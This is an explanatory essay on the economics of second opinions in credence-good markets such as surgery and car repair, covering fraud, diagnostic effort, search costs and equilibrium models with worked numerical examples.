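# Second opinions, diagnostic effort and the economics of expert search

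## What is a second opinion meant to fix?

A second opinion is one expert's judgment on a question that another expert has already answered. Patients seek one before an operation and car owners before an expensive repair, and some insurers and governments require one before they pay. Economists study second opinions because people seek them in markets where the seller knows what the buyer needs, the buyer does not, and the person who makes the diagnosis often earns money from the treatment. Whether a second opinion helps depends a good deal on what went wrong with the first.

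Suppose a patient has sciatica, pain that runs from the lower back down the leg, because a slipped disc is pressing on a nerve. After some weeks of painkillers and exercises, a surgeon looks at her scan and recommends a discectomy, an operation on the disc to free the nerve. She agrees, and a year later her leg no longer hurts. She will naturally conclude that the surgeon was right, but she doesn't know how she would have done without the operation. Most people with sciatica recover without surgery, as BMJ Group noted in *Surgery for sciatica reduces leg pain and disability for some people* (2023), and although discectomy works better than other treatment in the first months, its advantage is negligible after twelve months. She should therefore have expected roughly the same result after a year either way.

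A bad result would not show whether the surgeon's advice was right either. If her leg still hurts, the surgeon may have chosen the wrong treatment, or the right one may have failed. She could have found out that she didn't need the operation only by declining it and recovering anyway.

Economists call a service like this a credence good: its buyer cannot tell, even after receiving it, whether it was the one she needed. The idea goes back to Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A restaurant meal is different, because the diner knows by the end of the evening whether it was any good. With a credence good, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the buyer can see at most whether the problem is still there. If it has gone, she cannot distinguish the right treatment from too much treatment. (Some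 economists also use the term for things like organic food, where the buyer knows what she wants and cannot check that she got it. That is a separate problem.)

A seller can exploit this ignorance in several ways. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates them with a car whose cooler leaks. If a new gasket would stop the leak but the mechanic replaces the whole cooler, that is overtreatment. If the car needs a new cooler but he changes only the gasket, the leak comes back within days, and that is undertreatment. If he changes the gasket but bills for a cooler, that is overcharging. Overtreatment and undertreatment waste parts and labour, while overcharging only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, at least until customers grow wary and put off repairs.

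A dishonest expert chooses among these according to what the client can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer never sees the repair and pays only if the car runs. To cheat, the garage will do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one, since doing the expensive job would cost more and bring in the same money. A customer who asks to see the replaced parts prevents this. The garage can then cheat only by doing work the car did not need, and it will do so whenever the bigger job is more profitable.

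One real case in spinal surgery involved both. Aria Sabit, a neurosurgeon in California and then near Detroit, pleaded guilty to health care fraud in 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Detroit-Area Neurosurgeon Admits Causing Serious Bodily Injury to Patients*, Sabit had a stake in a company that sold spinal implants and paid surgeons according to the volume and complexity of their operations. He admitted that this money had led him, on a few occasions, to send patients for surgery they did not need or for more complex surgery than they needed. He also admitted billing insurers for implants he had never put in. An honest colleague who saw these patients beforehand might well have advised against the unnecessary operations. But a second opinion on whether to operate would not have caught the missing implants, because it does not check what happens in the operating theatre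 or what appears on the invoice.

### Three causes of bad advice

Much of the economic literature is about fraud, which provides the clearest examples. But an expert can also give bad advice without meaning to deceive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside two such possibilities in a footnote. The client may not be able to see how much effort the expert puts into the diagnosis, and experts may differ in ability. These possibilities matter as much as fraud for second opinions, because a second opinion affects each problem differently.

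A second opinion can fix misreporting, where a surgeon examines a patient and knows that exercises would be enough, but recommends an operation because it pays better. The second surgeon can correct this if he is competent and has no reason to tell the same lie, even if he is no more skilled than the first. The patient therefore needs to know how the second surgeon is paid.

In other cases the surgeon does not know the answer, because he has not done the work. He glances at the scan, does not test the leg's strength or ask whether the patient had the physiotherapy, and recommends what he usually recommends. Economists use the term diagnostic effort for the time and thought an expert puts into finding out what the client needs. The patient can time the appointment, but she cannot observe how hard the surgeon thought. A second opinion helps if the second surgeon does the work that the first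 one skipped, but his effort is just as hard to observe. If he agrees with the referral letter, he may have checked the diagnosis or only read the letter.

Finally, a surgeon can be sincere and thorough and still be wrong. The North Carolina Medical Society recommends second opinions partly because another doctor can catch what the first missed through bias or human error. Slipped discs also leave a lot of room for honest disagreement. Thavarajasingam, Salih and colleagues (2025), in *Indications for surgery versus conservative treatment*, reviewed the criteria that studies of disc surgery used. Most of the studies required a scan that showed a compressed nerve, and most required severe or persistent pain. But they varied widely in how they defined the failure of non-surgical treatment, which often decides whether to operate.

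Not all of that disagreement is error. An early operation offers faster relief but carries the risks of surgery, and two careful surgeons may weigh these differently for the same patient. She can then learn from a second opinion that she has a choice to make, which is useful even though it corrects no error. When there is a right answer, the second surgeon helps only if he does not repeat the first one's mistake. Two surgeons who learned the same rules and look at the same unclear scan may well agree and both be wrong, a tendency usually called error correlation.

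In practice the causes overlap. A surgeon whose income depends on operating may sincerely come to believe that most of his patients need an operation, and he may stop looking hard for reasons against it. The patient hears the same confident recommendation whether he is lying, guessing or mistaken, so she has to choose how to protect herself from bad advice without knowing which of these problems she faces.

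### Correcting a case and changing the first expert's behaviour

The second opinions discussed so far work by correction. The second surgeon disagrees with the first, and the patient changes course. This helps only patients who consult a second expert. It also requires that the first advice be wrong, that the second expert notice, and that the patient believe the right expert, even though she is equally unable to judge either.

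Deterrence works before the first expert gives an opinion. A surgeon who thinks his patient may see a colleague has a reason to examine her properly and report what he finds, because he may lose the operation and some of his reputation if the colleague contradicts him. If he behaves better for that reason, all his patients benefit, including those who would never have sought a second opinion. When experts recommend less because they know that their advice will be reviewed, this is called the sentinel effect.

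The prospect of a second opinion can deter lying and laziness. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a surgeon who is already doing his best has little room to improve, although he may check once more if he expects a review. It can also make advice worse. In The Conversation's *How getting a second opinion can stop you being ripped off*, researchers describe "pandering", in which an expert who fears losing a client tells the client what he wants to hear. For example, a mechanic who has found a serious fault may not mention it because an expensive quote looks like a swindle.

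The difference also affects how to judge a second-opinion programme. If second doctors endorse 95 of every 100 operations they review, the programme may be a waste of money, or it may be succeeding because surgeons have stopped proposing doubtful operations. Counting reversals measures only correction, so measuring deterrence requires comparing how many operations surgeons recommend with and without the programme.

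### Who asks, what the second expert knows, and what he sells

Second opinions come in several forms, and German health insurance is a convenient place to see them because its rules are changing. Patients there have a right to a second opinion before certain planned operations. KVBB's *Antrag auf Genehmigung zur Durchführung einer unabhängigen Zweitmeinung* (2026), a form for doctors who want to provide the service, lists removal of disc tissue among these operations but excludes operations made necessary by acute injuries or sudden neurological complications. The G-BA (2026), the committee that writes the detailed rules, describes the offer as voluntary in its leaflet for patients.

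This will change for some operations. Under a law of July 2026, the *Gesetz zur Stabilisierung der Beitragssätze in der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (Bundesgesetzblatt), a surgeon who operates without proof that the patient obtained a second opinion loses the right to payment from the insurer. By 31 March 2027, the G-BA must name the first operation this applies to, and it must add at least two a year after that. The surgeon only has to show that the consultation took place. Payment does not depend on the second doctor's agreement, so a patient who is advised against the operation may still have it.

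Voluntary second opinions reach patients who already have doubts, or who have the time and confidence to ask, and the surgeon has to guess which of his patients these will be. Under a mandatory scheme, he knows that somebody will look at every case. As an intermediate arrangement, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer mention Swiss insurers that give discounts of 10 to 15 percent to customers who commit in advance to getting a second opinion before certain kinds of surgery.

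A second opinion is blind if the second expert doesn't know the first expert's conclusion, and informed if he does. Ordinary medical practice is informed. Under the American Medical Association's *1.2.3 Consultation, Referral, and Second Opinions* (2022), doctors who seek or provide a consultation have a duty to share the patient's health information. The German procedure is informed by design, since the second doctor gives an opinion on the operation that a colleague has recommended. An informed doctor need not repeat every test, and he can look for the weak step in his colleague's reasoning. But he loses some independence, because he can adopt his colleague's answer without much thought. When the second opinion is blind and both experts reach the same unusual diagnosis, the patient has better grounds to think that both investigated the case.

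Blinding can be partial. A second doctor can receive the scan and the test results without the letter that interprets them. The patient's question is harder to hide, because a patient who asks a spine surgeon about a disc operation has already revealed most of what the first surgeon thought.

The last distinction is between an adviser who only advises and one who also sells the treatment. The German law bars the doctor or hospital that will perform the operation from giving the second opinion. American practice is looser. *Second opinions*, guidance from the Washington State Medical Association (WSMA), lets second-opinion doctors take over the patient's care, though they may decline to avoid a conflict of interest. Mindl and Ndiaye (2026), in *Verpflichtende Zweitmeinung bei planbaren Eingriffen*, think the German rule is central. They argue that a programme which merely sends the patient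 to another surgeon with the same reasons to operate reproduces the problem it should solve.

Separating diagnosis from treatment seems a sound remedy for misreporting. It does less about the other causes of bad advice. An adviser with nothing to sell has no reason to invent a need for surgery, but he also has no sale to lose if he is careless, and he can be as mistaken as anyone. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that separation suits services where diagnosis and treatment are easy to divide, such as prescribing and selling drugs. In surgery and car repair, where it is cheaper for one person to do both, separating them may only replace one inefficiency with another.

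### Search cost and equilibrium

All of this depends on whether people use second opinions, which depends on search cost, the money, time and trouble it takes to consult one more expert. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, the economist Winand Emons observes that once a mechanic has opened a transmission to find the fault, repairing it there and then is cheaper than putting it back together and paying another garage to open it again. A patient in an emergency may have no time to consult another doctor. Under the new German law, the doctor must normally tell the patient about the right to a second opinion at least ten working days before the operation, or fifteen where the second opinion is mandatory, and the insurer pays for copying the records. Patients may also worry about offending their doctor. The AMA forbids physicians to drop a patient solely because she has sought advice from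 someone they did not recommend.

Higher search costs reduce correction because fewer patients seek a second opinion. They also weaken deterrence, because a surgeon who knows that his patients will not go elsewhere has nothing to fear from colleagues. To work out the overall effect, economists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by acting differently, given what everybody else does.

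The threat of a second opinion is unlikely to keep every surgeon honest by itself. If every surgeon were careful and truthful, a patient would gain nothing from a second opinion to justify its cost, so patients would stop seeking them. Surgeons could then cut corners or exaggerate without risk, and some would. As bad advice spread, second opinions would become worthwhile again, at least while a patient could expect better from the next surgeon than she got from the last.

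## Does the chance of a second opinion keep experts honest?

Darby and Karni noted in 1973 that experts limit their fraud for fear that the client will go elsewhere. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, examined how far clients' search for other opinions can keep experts honest. Suppose that mechanics can find a fault without much effort, are all equally good, and earn more by claiming a big fault than by admitting to a small one. Full honesty cannot last in this market, because customers who trust every mechanic stop checking. Liu and Moriya (2025) explain in *Search in Credence Goods Markets* that this is true however little a second visit costs, unless it is free.

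Wolinsky also described a solution in which experts divide up the work. In Wolinsky's example, backyard garages do only small repairs. They gain nothing by inventing a big fault, because the customer would take that job elsewhere. If they get paid only when the car runs, they can't pass off a big fault as a small one either. Customers go to these garages first, and those with serious faults go on to a certified dealership. Everybody gets the right repair at the right price, but customers with serious faults pay for two diagnoses.

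Experts' honesty depends more on reputation when a second visit is expensive. In an earlier version of the paper, Wolinsky (1991) expected binding estimates and comparison shopping in markets where visits are cheap and diagnoses accurate. In other markets, he expected experts to bill afterwards and stay honest to protect their reputations. Reputation and second opinions can also work together. In *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2018), repeat customers check on experts by sometimes refusing their services, and a second opinion makes this check cheaper.

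### When nobody needs a second opinion

Dulleck and Kerschbamer examined why anyone would need two diagnoses by listing four assumptions and dropping them in turn. In their model, a car has either a minor or a major fault. The major repair fixes either fault, and the minor repair fixes only the minor one.

*Homogeneity* means that all customers are equally likely to have a major fault and place the same value on a working car. *Commitment* means that a customer must have the repair done at the garage that diagnosed the fault. *Verifiability* means that the customer can prove which repair she got, so the garage can't bill for one it did not do. *Liability* means that the garage may not do the minor repair when the car needs the major one. If homogeneity and commitment hold, either verifiability or liability is enough to make every expert honest, because experts can then post prices that remove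 their own temptation to lie.

Suppose a minor repair costs a garage €100 and a major one €700, and one car in five has a major fault. If only liability holds, competing garages charge everyone the average cost, €220. A mechanic gains nothing by exaggerating, since the bill is the same. If only verifiability holds, garages add the same profit to both repairs, say €50, and charge €150 and €750. A mechanic earns the same whichever repair he recommends, so he has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. Competition pushes that profit towards zero.

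If neither holds, a garage always does the minor repair and bills for the major one. Customers who expect this may stay away. If customers are not all alike and a seller has market power, he may offer a careful diagnosis to some and sell the others the major repair without properly checking what they need.

Customers who are free to leave can seek a second opinion. Suppose each visit to a garage, including the diagnosis, costs the customer €150, and every garage charges a uniform €220 for repairs, whether minor or major. A newcomer offers only minor repairs, at €150. A customer who tries him first expects to spend €344 in total, allowing for the chance that she then has to visit an ordinary garage, compared with €370 if she goes straight to the ordinary garage. Everyone therefore tries the newcomer first, and the ordinary garages can't sustain the uniform price because they are left with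 major faults that cost €700 each to repair.

Equal profits on both repairs avoid this weakness, because customers with minor faults aren't subsidising anyone. But equal profits keep a mechanic honest only if the customer can check which repair he did. Costly double diagnosis therefore arises only when commitment and verifiability both fail and a second visit is cheap enough. In this example, the uniform price would hold if a visit cost more than €480.

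Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that real prices give experts the same profit on every repair. Few people would accept a garage making as many euros of profit on a fuse as on an engine. Half seriously, they advised choosing an expert with a long queue. A busy mechanic can fill his hours with other work, so his profit has to be equal per hour rather than per repair, and such prices look more reasonable.

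Medicine fits these assumptions less well than car repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer thought commitment was a fair description of surgery, where diagnosis and treatment go together. That holds when a surgeon finds something unexpected during an operation, but the sciatica patient hears the recommendation in a consulting room and has time to go elsewhere. Liability is also weak, since a good operation can fail. The model also leaves out insurance, and a patient whose insurer pays has less reason to care about the price.

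### How much lying survives

Suppose now that prices are fixed at €300 for the minor repair and €700 for the major one. Customers can leave after a diagnosis and cannot see which repair they got, but the mechanic must make the car run. He earns €200 from an honest minor repair and nothing from a genuine major one. If he does the minor repair and bills for the major one, he earns €600.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's overcharging equilibrium, which the economists Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter outlined in 1987, mechanics lie to some customers with minor faults, and customers reject some recommendations of a major repair. Each side would do worse if the other could predict its choices. Customers who reject a recommendation visit one more mechanic and accept whatever that mechanic recommends. Mechanics don't know which customers are on their second visit.

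For customers to accept sometimes and leave sometimes, the two choices must be equally good. Write ω for the chance that a mechanic calls a minor fault major, and h for the share of cars with major faults. The cost of another visit, d, must equal what the customer can expect to save:

d = (difference between the two bills) × (1 − h)ω / [h + (1 − h)ω] × (1 − ω)

The fraction in the middle is the chance that the fault is minor, given that the mechanic called it major. The last term is the chance that the next mechanic tells the truth. If a visit costs €150 and the bills differ by €400, the equation holds when mechanics lie to one in four customers with minor faults. Half of all major recommendations are then false, and the next mechanic is honest three times in four. The expected saving from a second visit is therefore €400 × 1/2 × 3/4 = €150, which equals the cost of the visit.

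Mechanics must also be indifferent, or they would always lie or never lie. Write α for the chance that a customer accepts a major recommendation on her first visit. An honest answer earns a sure profit, and a lie earns a larger one only if the customer stays:

honest profit = (profit from lying) × [α + ω(1 − α)] / [1 + ω(1 − α)]

The fraction is the chance that the lie succeeds, including with customers on their second visit, who will accept any recommendation. Here it must be one third, because €600 × 1/3 is €200. It equals one third if customers accept one in five major recommendations on their first visit.

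Of 100 customers, 80 have minor faults. The first mechanic tells 60 of these the truth and falsely tells the other 20 that they need the major repair. He also correctly tells the 20 customers with major faults that they need it. Of the 40 who hear "major", 8 accept and 32 go elsewhere. Half of those 32 have minor faults, and the second mechanic tells 12 of these 16 the truth. In total, 8 customers pay too much, because 4 accepted the first mechanic's lie and 4 were lied to twice.

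If nobody could leave, mechanics would lie to all 80. The threat of a second opinion thus spares 60 customers from being lied to, while actual second opinions correct the lie for only 12. Those 12 save €4,800 in total, exactly what the 32 second visits cost, so counting the corrections alone, second opinions just break even.

If a visit in this example cost only €50 and prices stayed the same, mechanics would lie to about 4 percent of customers with minor faults instead of 25 percent. Fewer customers would get a second opinion, about 16 in 100 rather than 32, because most major recommendations would be true. The value of a second visit is limited because the first recommendation is probably right when lying is rare, and the second mechanic will probably lie too when it is common. At these prices a second visit is never worth more than about €153, so if a visit cost €160, customers would stop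 getting second opinions and every mechanic would lie every time.

For the same reason, there are other equilibria besides the one at one lie in four. The customers' equation has another solution at three lies in eight, though it looks fragile, since any further lying there makes second visits less worthwhile and so encourages still more. If every mechanic always lies, customers have no reason to visit a second one, so a market can stay in this state even when second opinions are cheap.

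All this holds only if experts cannot freely change their prices. Suppose one mechanic advertises minor repairs at €350 and major ones at €1,000. Nobody would pay him €1,000 when a second visit and a major repair elsewhere cost €850 in total, so he gains nothing by inventing major faults. Customers realise this and go to him first, even though he charges €50 more than his rivals for a minor repair. Others copy him, the price of minor repairs falls to cost, and the market ends up with Wolinsky's specialists. Each of the 20 customers with major faults still pays for a second visit, but nobody overpays.

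Dulleck and Kerschbamer said that the price rule that sustains experts' lying was unrealistic. It is more plausible in medicine, where governments and insurers often set doctors' fees, so a surgeon may be unable to prove his honesty by charging unusual ones.

### Does cheaper search make experts more honest?

In the garage example, all customers face the same search cost and know the prices in advance. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes both assumptions. Some customers, the "shoppers", can visit every expert for free, while the "searchers" pay for each visit after the first. Customers learn an expert's price only when they visit him. They can verify the repair, so an expert who falsely recommends a major repair must carry it out at full cost. He makes such a recommendation only if he earns more on major repairs than on minor ones.

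If search costs are high enough, all experts recommend the major repair to everyone. At somewhat lower costs they cheat some of the time, and at low enough costs they are all honest. This happens because experts compete on price for the shoppers, and a searcher with a low search cost will not pay much more than the shoppers do. This lowers the profit on both repairs until experts expect the same profit from each and have no reason to cheat. Without shoppers, prices in this kind of model rise to the monopoly level, because a searcher expects the next expert to charge just as much.

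Cao and colleagues found, however, that when search costs are in the middle range, a fall in them can increase both cheating and prices. When most experts are honest, slightly lower search costs mainly make the honest ones compete harder with each other, so honesty becomes less profitable. When cheating is common, the added competition mostly affects dishonest experts, and cheating falls. A small reduction in search costs could therefore increase cheating where a large one would reduce it. *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* (2016) reported a laboratory test in which allowing second opinions made the market more efficient when search costs were low but not when they were high.

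Liu and Moriya kept prices fixed and gave customers another reason to search, which is that some experts suit them better than others. A patient may prefer a doctor who explains things clearly or has convenient hours. Customers who trust every expert will still leave one who suits them badly, and may then discover by accident that he lied. Unlike Wolinsky's identical experts, these experts can all be honest at once if search costs are low enough and lying is not too profitable.

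Suppose there are many mechanics like the one who earns €200 by honesty and €600 by lying. Suppose also that a customer's fit with a mechanic is worth between €0 and €100 to her, with every value equally likely, and that each further visit costs her €8. Her best strategy is to keep looking until she finds a fit worth at least €60, so only 40 percent of the customers a mechanic sees are on their first visit. The rest have already heard the truth from another mechanic and will turn down a false recommendation, however much they like him. A lie therefore succeeds 40 percent as often as the truth. Since 40 percent of €600 is €240, lying still pays better than honesty. If a visit costs only €2, customers keep looking until they find a fit worth at least €80, and a lie succeeds only 20 percent as often as the truth. Lying is then worth €120, less than the €200 from honesty, so mechanics tell the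 truth.

A website that matches customers to suitable experts can undo this. Suppose the website removes all mechanics whose fit would be worth less than €70. Customers are happier with the first mechanic they meet, so more of them stay, and about 37 percent of the customers he sees are now on their first visit. Lying is worth €219 again, more than €200. Liu and Moriya concluded that better matching can increase cheating by giving customers less reason to shop around. They also found that price competition can weaken honesty, because it cuts the profit on the cheap repair that an honest expert has to recommend. Their mechanism depends on people changing experts for reasons unrelated to trust. That seems likely for a family doctor or a financial adviser, and less likely for a surgeon the patient expects to see only a few times.

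### The cheap repair as bait

In the overcharging equilibrium and the search models of Cao and colleagues and Liu and Moriya, the expert must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Doing Less for More*. In their model, the customer pays for a minor repair even if it fails, and can then go back to the same garage or find a new one. Going back takes less effort because she already knows where the garage is and how to deal with it. A dishonest mechanic can exploit this by selling her a minor repair he knows will fail, then selling her the major repair when she returns.

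Suppose a minor repair costs the customer €200 and a major one €500, finding a new garage costs €100, and returning to the old one costs nothing. Half of all mechanics are honest, and half of all faults are minor. A mechanic recommends new wiring, the minor repair. The customer expects to spend €450 if she accepts, allowing for the chance that the repair fails and she has to come back, and €525 if she leaves. So she accepts, although she knows the mechanic may be cheating her. Under the formulas of Xu and colleagues, every dishonest mechanic in this case always recommends the wrong repair, major for minor faults and minor for major ones, and the customers accept.

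Higher search costs make both kinds of cheating more likely, so cheap second opinions help here too. But customers can be worse off when more experts are honest, because customers become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts exploit that. Customers can also do worse when experts cannot see a customer's earlier diagnoses, which is a drawback of blind second opinions.

The bait works only if the customer returns to the same mechanic. In Xu and colleagues' model she can make only two visits, and by the second every mechanic will recommend the major repair, since the fault has proved to be major. Going back therefore saves her the cost of finding a new garage, even though she now knows that the first mechanic cheated her. Many real customers would be too angry to return, a possibility that Xu and colleagues consider in an extension. The argument is more convincing when the customer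 can't tell a dishonest repair from bad luck, as is often the case with a limping dog or a crashing database.

### When experts also make mistakes

Experts can misdiagnose a fault as well as lie about it. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, studied what happens when experts get better at diagnosis. If experts get better at recognising minor problems, more frequent lying may cancel out the improvement, while customers seek second opinions just as often as before.

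The first garage example suggests why. A customer who is told her car has a major fault cares about the chance that this is false, whether the mechanic lied or made a mistake. That chance has to stay at the level where a second visit is just worth its cost. Suppose that mechanics' equipment misreads 10 percent of minor faults as major, and that different garages make their mistakes independently. Mechanics can then lie to another 15 percent of customers with minor faults before a second visit becomes worth more than it costs. If better equipment removes the mistakes, they can lie to 25 percent, so customers hear as many false recommendations as before, but all of them are now deliberate. This is a reason to be cautious about better diagnostic tools in markets where the expert also sells the treatment. Baumann and Rasch found that the effects are harder to predict when experts also miss some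 major problems.

Second opinions can make advice worse even if experts mostly want what is best for the client. In *The loser's curse in the search for advice* (Au, 2019), a surgeon gains if an operation she performs succeeds, loses if it fails, and gets nothing if the patient goes elsewhere. Each surgeon runs her own imperfect test, and a patient can consult as many surgeons as he likes for a small cost.

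Suppose a surgeon's test comes out slightly against an operation. If she were the only surgeon, she would advise against it. But she knows that the patient is consulting other surgeons and will have the operation with her only if enough of them have encouraged him. A recommendation from her to operate therefore matters only when the others' tests looked good, and in those cases the operation is probably right after all, so she recommends it. The other surgeons reason the same way, and the patient learns very little from a recommendation to operate. In some versions of the model, he learns nothing from unlimited cheap opinions, though he would have learned something from a single surgeon.

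The exception is when a test can sometimes prove that the operation is wrong. A surgeon who sees such a result will say no, so a patient who asks enough surgeons will learn the truth. Where no test can do this, Au suggests that higher consultation fees, or even contracts that forbid second opinions, could leave patients better off. The argument assumes that surgeons calculate a good deal, but it is easy to imagine a surgeon in a busy clinic thinking, more crudely, that somebody else would have stopped this patient if the operation were a bad idea.

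Wolinsky had also noticed that when experts can make mistakes, customers who search make everyone else worse off, and prices tend to rise. In all of these models, the expert does carry out the diagnosis. Whether he does it properly when nobody can see his effort is a separate problem.

### Why some experts sell only second opinions

Some experts, often the better and more expensive ones, mainly give second opinions. Sarvary (2002), in *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions*, explained this with a model in which experts sell only advice and always say what they believe.

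A hypothetical company is deciding whether to launch a product. The launch costs €400,000, and there is a 50 percent chance of demand, in which case it brings in €1 million. Without advice, the company would go ahead. It can ask an ordinary consultant, who is right 65 percent of the time and whose report costs €10,000 to produce. It can also ask a star consultant, who is right 80 percent of the time and whose report costs €90,000 to produce.

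As a first opinion, the star's report is worth €100,000 to the company, which leaves the star a profit of at most €10,000. Suppose the company asks the ordinary consultant first. If he says "launch", he confirms what the company already meant to do, and the star's report is then worth only €34,000, less than it costs to produce. If he says "don't launch", the company is much less sure what to do, and the star's report is worth €116,000, so the star can earn €26,000. This happens half the time, so the star earns €13,000 on average, more than he would if the ordinary consultant did not exist. The cheaper consultant in effect finds the clients who most need the better one. Both consultants benefit, but the company doesn't gain from the second opinion, because Sarvary assumes that the star can charge its full value.

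The arrangement depends on the star's work costing more to produce, and on advice of middling quality. If both consultants are very reliable, a second report adds little, so both compete for the first sale. Sarvary thought this explained why accounting firms cut their prices to win new clients and do not specialise in second audits. If both are unreliable, each would rather sell the second report, and both charge high prices. His example was the large firms that advise companies on new technology, whose clients often hired several of them and complained about the quality.

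The value of the star's report also depends on how far the two consultants rely on the same information. After a "don't launch", the report is worth €116,000 if they make their mistakes independently. If their errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow, so that the ordinary consultant is wrong whenever the star is, it is worth only €90,000. The report costs exactly that much to produce, so the star gains nothing by selling it.

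## Why do experts put too little effort into diagnosis?

A mechanic who earns the same profit on every repair has no reason to lie about what a car needs, but he also has no reason to find out. In the garage example, mechanics who charged €50 above cost for both repairs were honest because they already knew the fault. Suppose tracing the fault takes €20 worth of a mechanic's time. He keeps €30 if he does it properly, and €50 if he glances under the bonnet and names a repair. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2018) proved that when nobody can observe whether an expert made a diagnosis, equal profits never induce him to make one that takes effort.

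Charging a fee for the diagnosis does not give the mechanic a reason to look carefully, because he collects it whether or not he looks. He has to lose something when he is wrong. A refund for failed repairs would penalize him, but only if the customer could prove the failure. A patient whose leg still hurts, for example, cannot prove that the treatment failed. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) studied whether clients can penalize carelessness by comparing opinions.

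### Searching for two opinions that match

Suppose a laptop keeps crashing, and any of a great many faults could be responsible. The right repair is worth €100 to the owner, and any other is worth nothing. Each visit to a technician costs her €10 in time and travel, and she pays €40 for any repair. Testing costs the technician €10 and always reveals the fault. If he skips the tests, he has to guess, and with so many possible faults his guess is always wrong. The owner can't see whether he tested, and he doesn't know whether she has already been to another technician. Repairs cost him nothing to carry out, so once he knows the fault he has no reason to lie about it.

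If the owner seeks a repair, she has two sensible strategies. She can buy the first repair anyone recommends, or she can keep visiting technicians until two name the same fault. In this model, two guesses never match, so if two technicians agree, both must have done the tests.

It makes no sense for a customer to get a second opinion that contradicts the first and then pick one of the two. Suppose technicians do the tests 87 percent of the time, so the first opinion is 87 percent likely to be right. If a second contradicts it, each has only a 47 percent chance of being right, and there is a 7 percent chance that both are wrong. She is now less sure what to buy than she was after one visit, so if the second visit was worth making, a third is too.

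Write V for the value of the right repair, p for its price, s for the cost of a visit and d for any diagnosis fee. Let x be the probability that a technician does the tests. On average it takes 1/x visits to find one technician who did them, and 2/x to find two. The owner's expected gain is therefore:

buying after one opinion: xV − p − (s + d)

searching for a match: V − p − 2(s + d)/x

If every technician did the tests, she would buy after one opinion. So would every other customer, and a technician could then skip the tests without losing a sale. If no technician did the tests, a match would never come and customers would stay at home. A working market has to lie somewhere between, with some customers checking and others not, and this requires the two strategies to be equally good:

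V(1 − x) = (s + d)(2/x − 1)

The left side is what she can expect to lose by trusting a single opinion, and the right side is the cost of the extra visits she needs for a match. With V at €100, s at €10 and no diagnosis fee, the two sides are equal when technicians test about 87 percent of the time and again at about 23 percent. Checking is the better strategy only between these two levels. One opinion is fairly safe at 87 percent, even though a match takes only 2.3 visits, while at 23 percent trusting one opinion is very risky but a match takes almost nine visits.

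As visits become more expensive, the two levels converge, and they meet when s + d reaches V(3 − 2√2), about 17 percent of the value of the repair. Above that, checking is never worth the money. In the higher solution, technicians test 94 percent of the time if a visit costs €5 and 75 percent if it costs €15. If it costs €18, nobody checks or tests, and the market closes.

This is also why a diagnosis fee can backfire. The technician gets the fee whether or not he makes an effort, so it gives him no reason to work, and it makes checking more expensive. In the laptop example, an €8 fee would raise the cost of an opinion to €18.

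### How many customers have to check

A technician sees two kinds of customer and can't tell them apart. Some will buy whatever he recommends. The others will buy from him only if he is right, and even then he gets just half of these sales, because another technician will have given the same answer. Write m for the share of his visitors who are checking. Testing is just worth its cost when:

m × p/2 = c

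where c is the cost of the tests. Since m can't be more than 1, the price must be at least 2c, or €20 here. At a price of €40, half of all visitors must be checking. The tests then raise his chance of a sale by a quarter, and a quarter of €40 is the €10 they cost.

Because customers who check make more visits, fewer than half of all customers need to do it. If f is the share who buy after one opinion, then:

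f = (1 − 2c/p) / [1 − (2 − x)c/p]

When technicians test 87 percent of the time, this gives 70 percent. So of 100 customers, 70 buy at once and 30 look for a match. Those 30 make about 70 visits between them, which gives the technician his even mix. In total, 91 customers get the right repair, and 9 pay €40 for a repair that does nothing. (The other solution, at 23 percent, cannot occur at this price. A repair with a 23 percent chance of working is worth €23, and it would cost €50 including the visit.)

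In the model, a higher price does not make technicians more careful. Their effort depends only on what the repair is worth to customers and what an opinion costs them. If the price rises, technicians have more to lose from a wrong diagnosis, so fewer customers need to check it to keep effort at the same level. Cheaper tests have the same effect. In the table, technicians in the laptop market test 87 percent of the time at all three prices.

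| Price of a repair | Customers who buy after one opinion | Visits per customer | Customer's gain | Technicians' profit per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 0% | 2.3 | €57 | €0 | €57 |
| €40 | 70% | 1.4 | €37 | €28 | €65 |
| €77 | 87% | 1.2 | €0 | €67 | €67 |

If every technician did the tests and every customer trusted him, the total benefit to customers and technicians would be €80. No price achieves this, because technicians would have no reason to do the tests if customers always trusted them. Higher prices bring the total closer to €80 because customers make fewer visits, but the technicians receive all of the gain. A regulator who cares about customers would choose a price near €20, and one who cares only about the total would choose €77.

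### Why price cutting makes it worse

All this assumes that technicians cannot choose their prices. Suppose they all charge €40 and one of them advertises €36. His customers are more willing to buy from him without checking, so he tests slightly less often, 86.4 percent of the time instead of 87. The reduced testing costs a customer about 60 cents on average, but she saves €4 on the price, so she goes to him. His rivals have to follow, and then somebody can undercut them all again. This can happen at any price while technicians are as careful as they are here.

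In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, technicians can set their own prices only in the lower solution, where they rarely do the tests. Suppose the tests cost €5 and all technicians charge €12, a price at which they test 23 percent of the time. If one of them cuts his price to €11, he will test only 21.6 percent of the time. A customer would lose €1.40 from the less frequent testing, which is more than the €1 she saves, so she turns down the discount and the price stays at €12. At that price, almost half of all customers buy a useless repair, and the average customer gains about €1. If a regulator fixed the price at €40, the average customer could gain €37, even though the repair would cost her more than three times as much.

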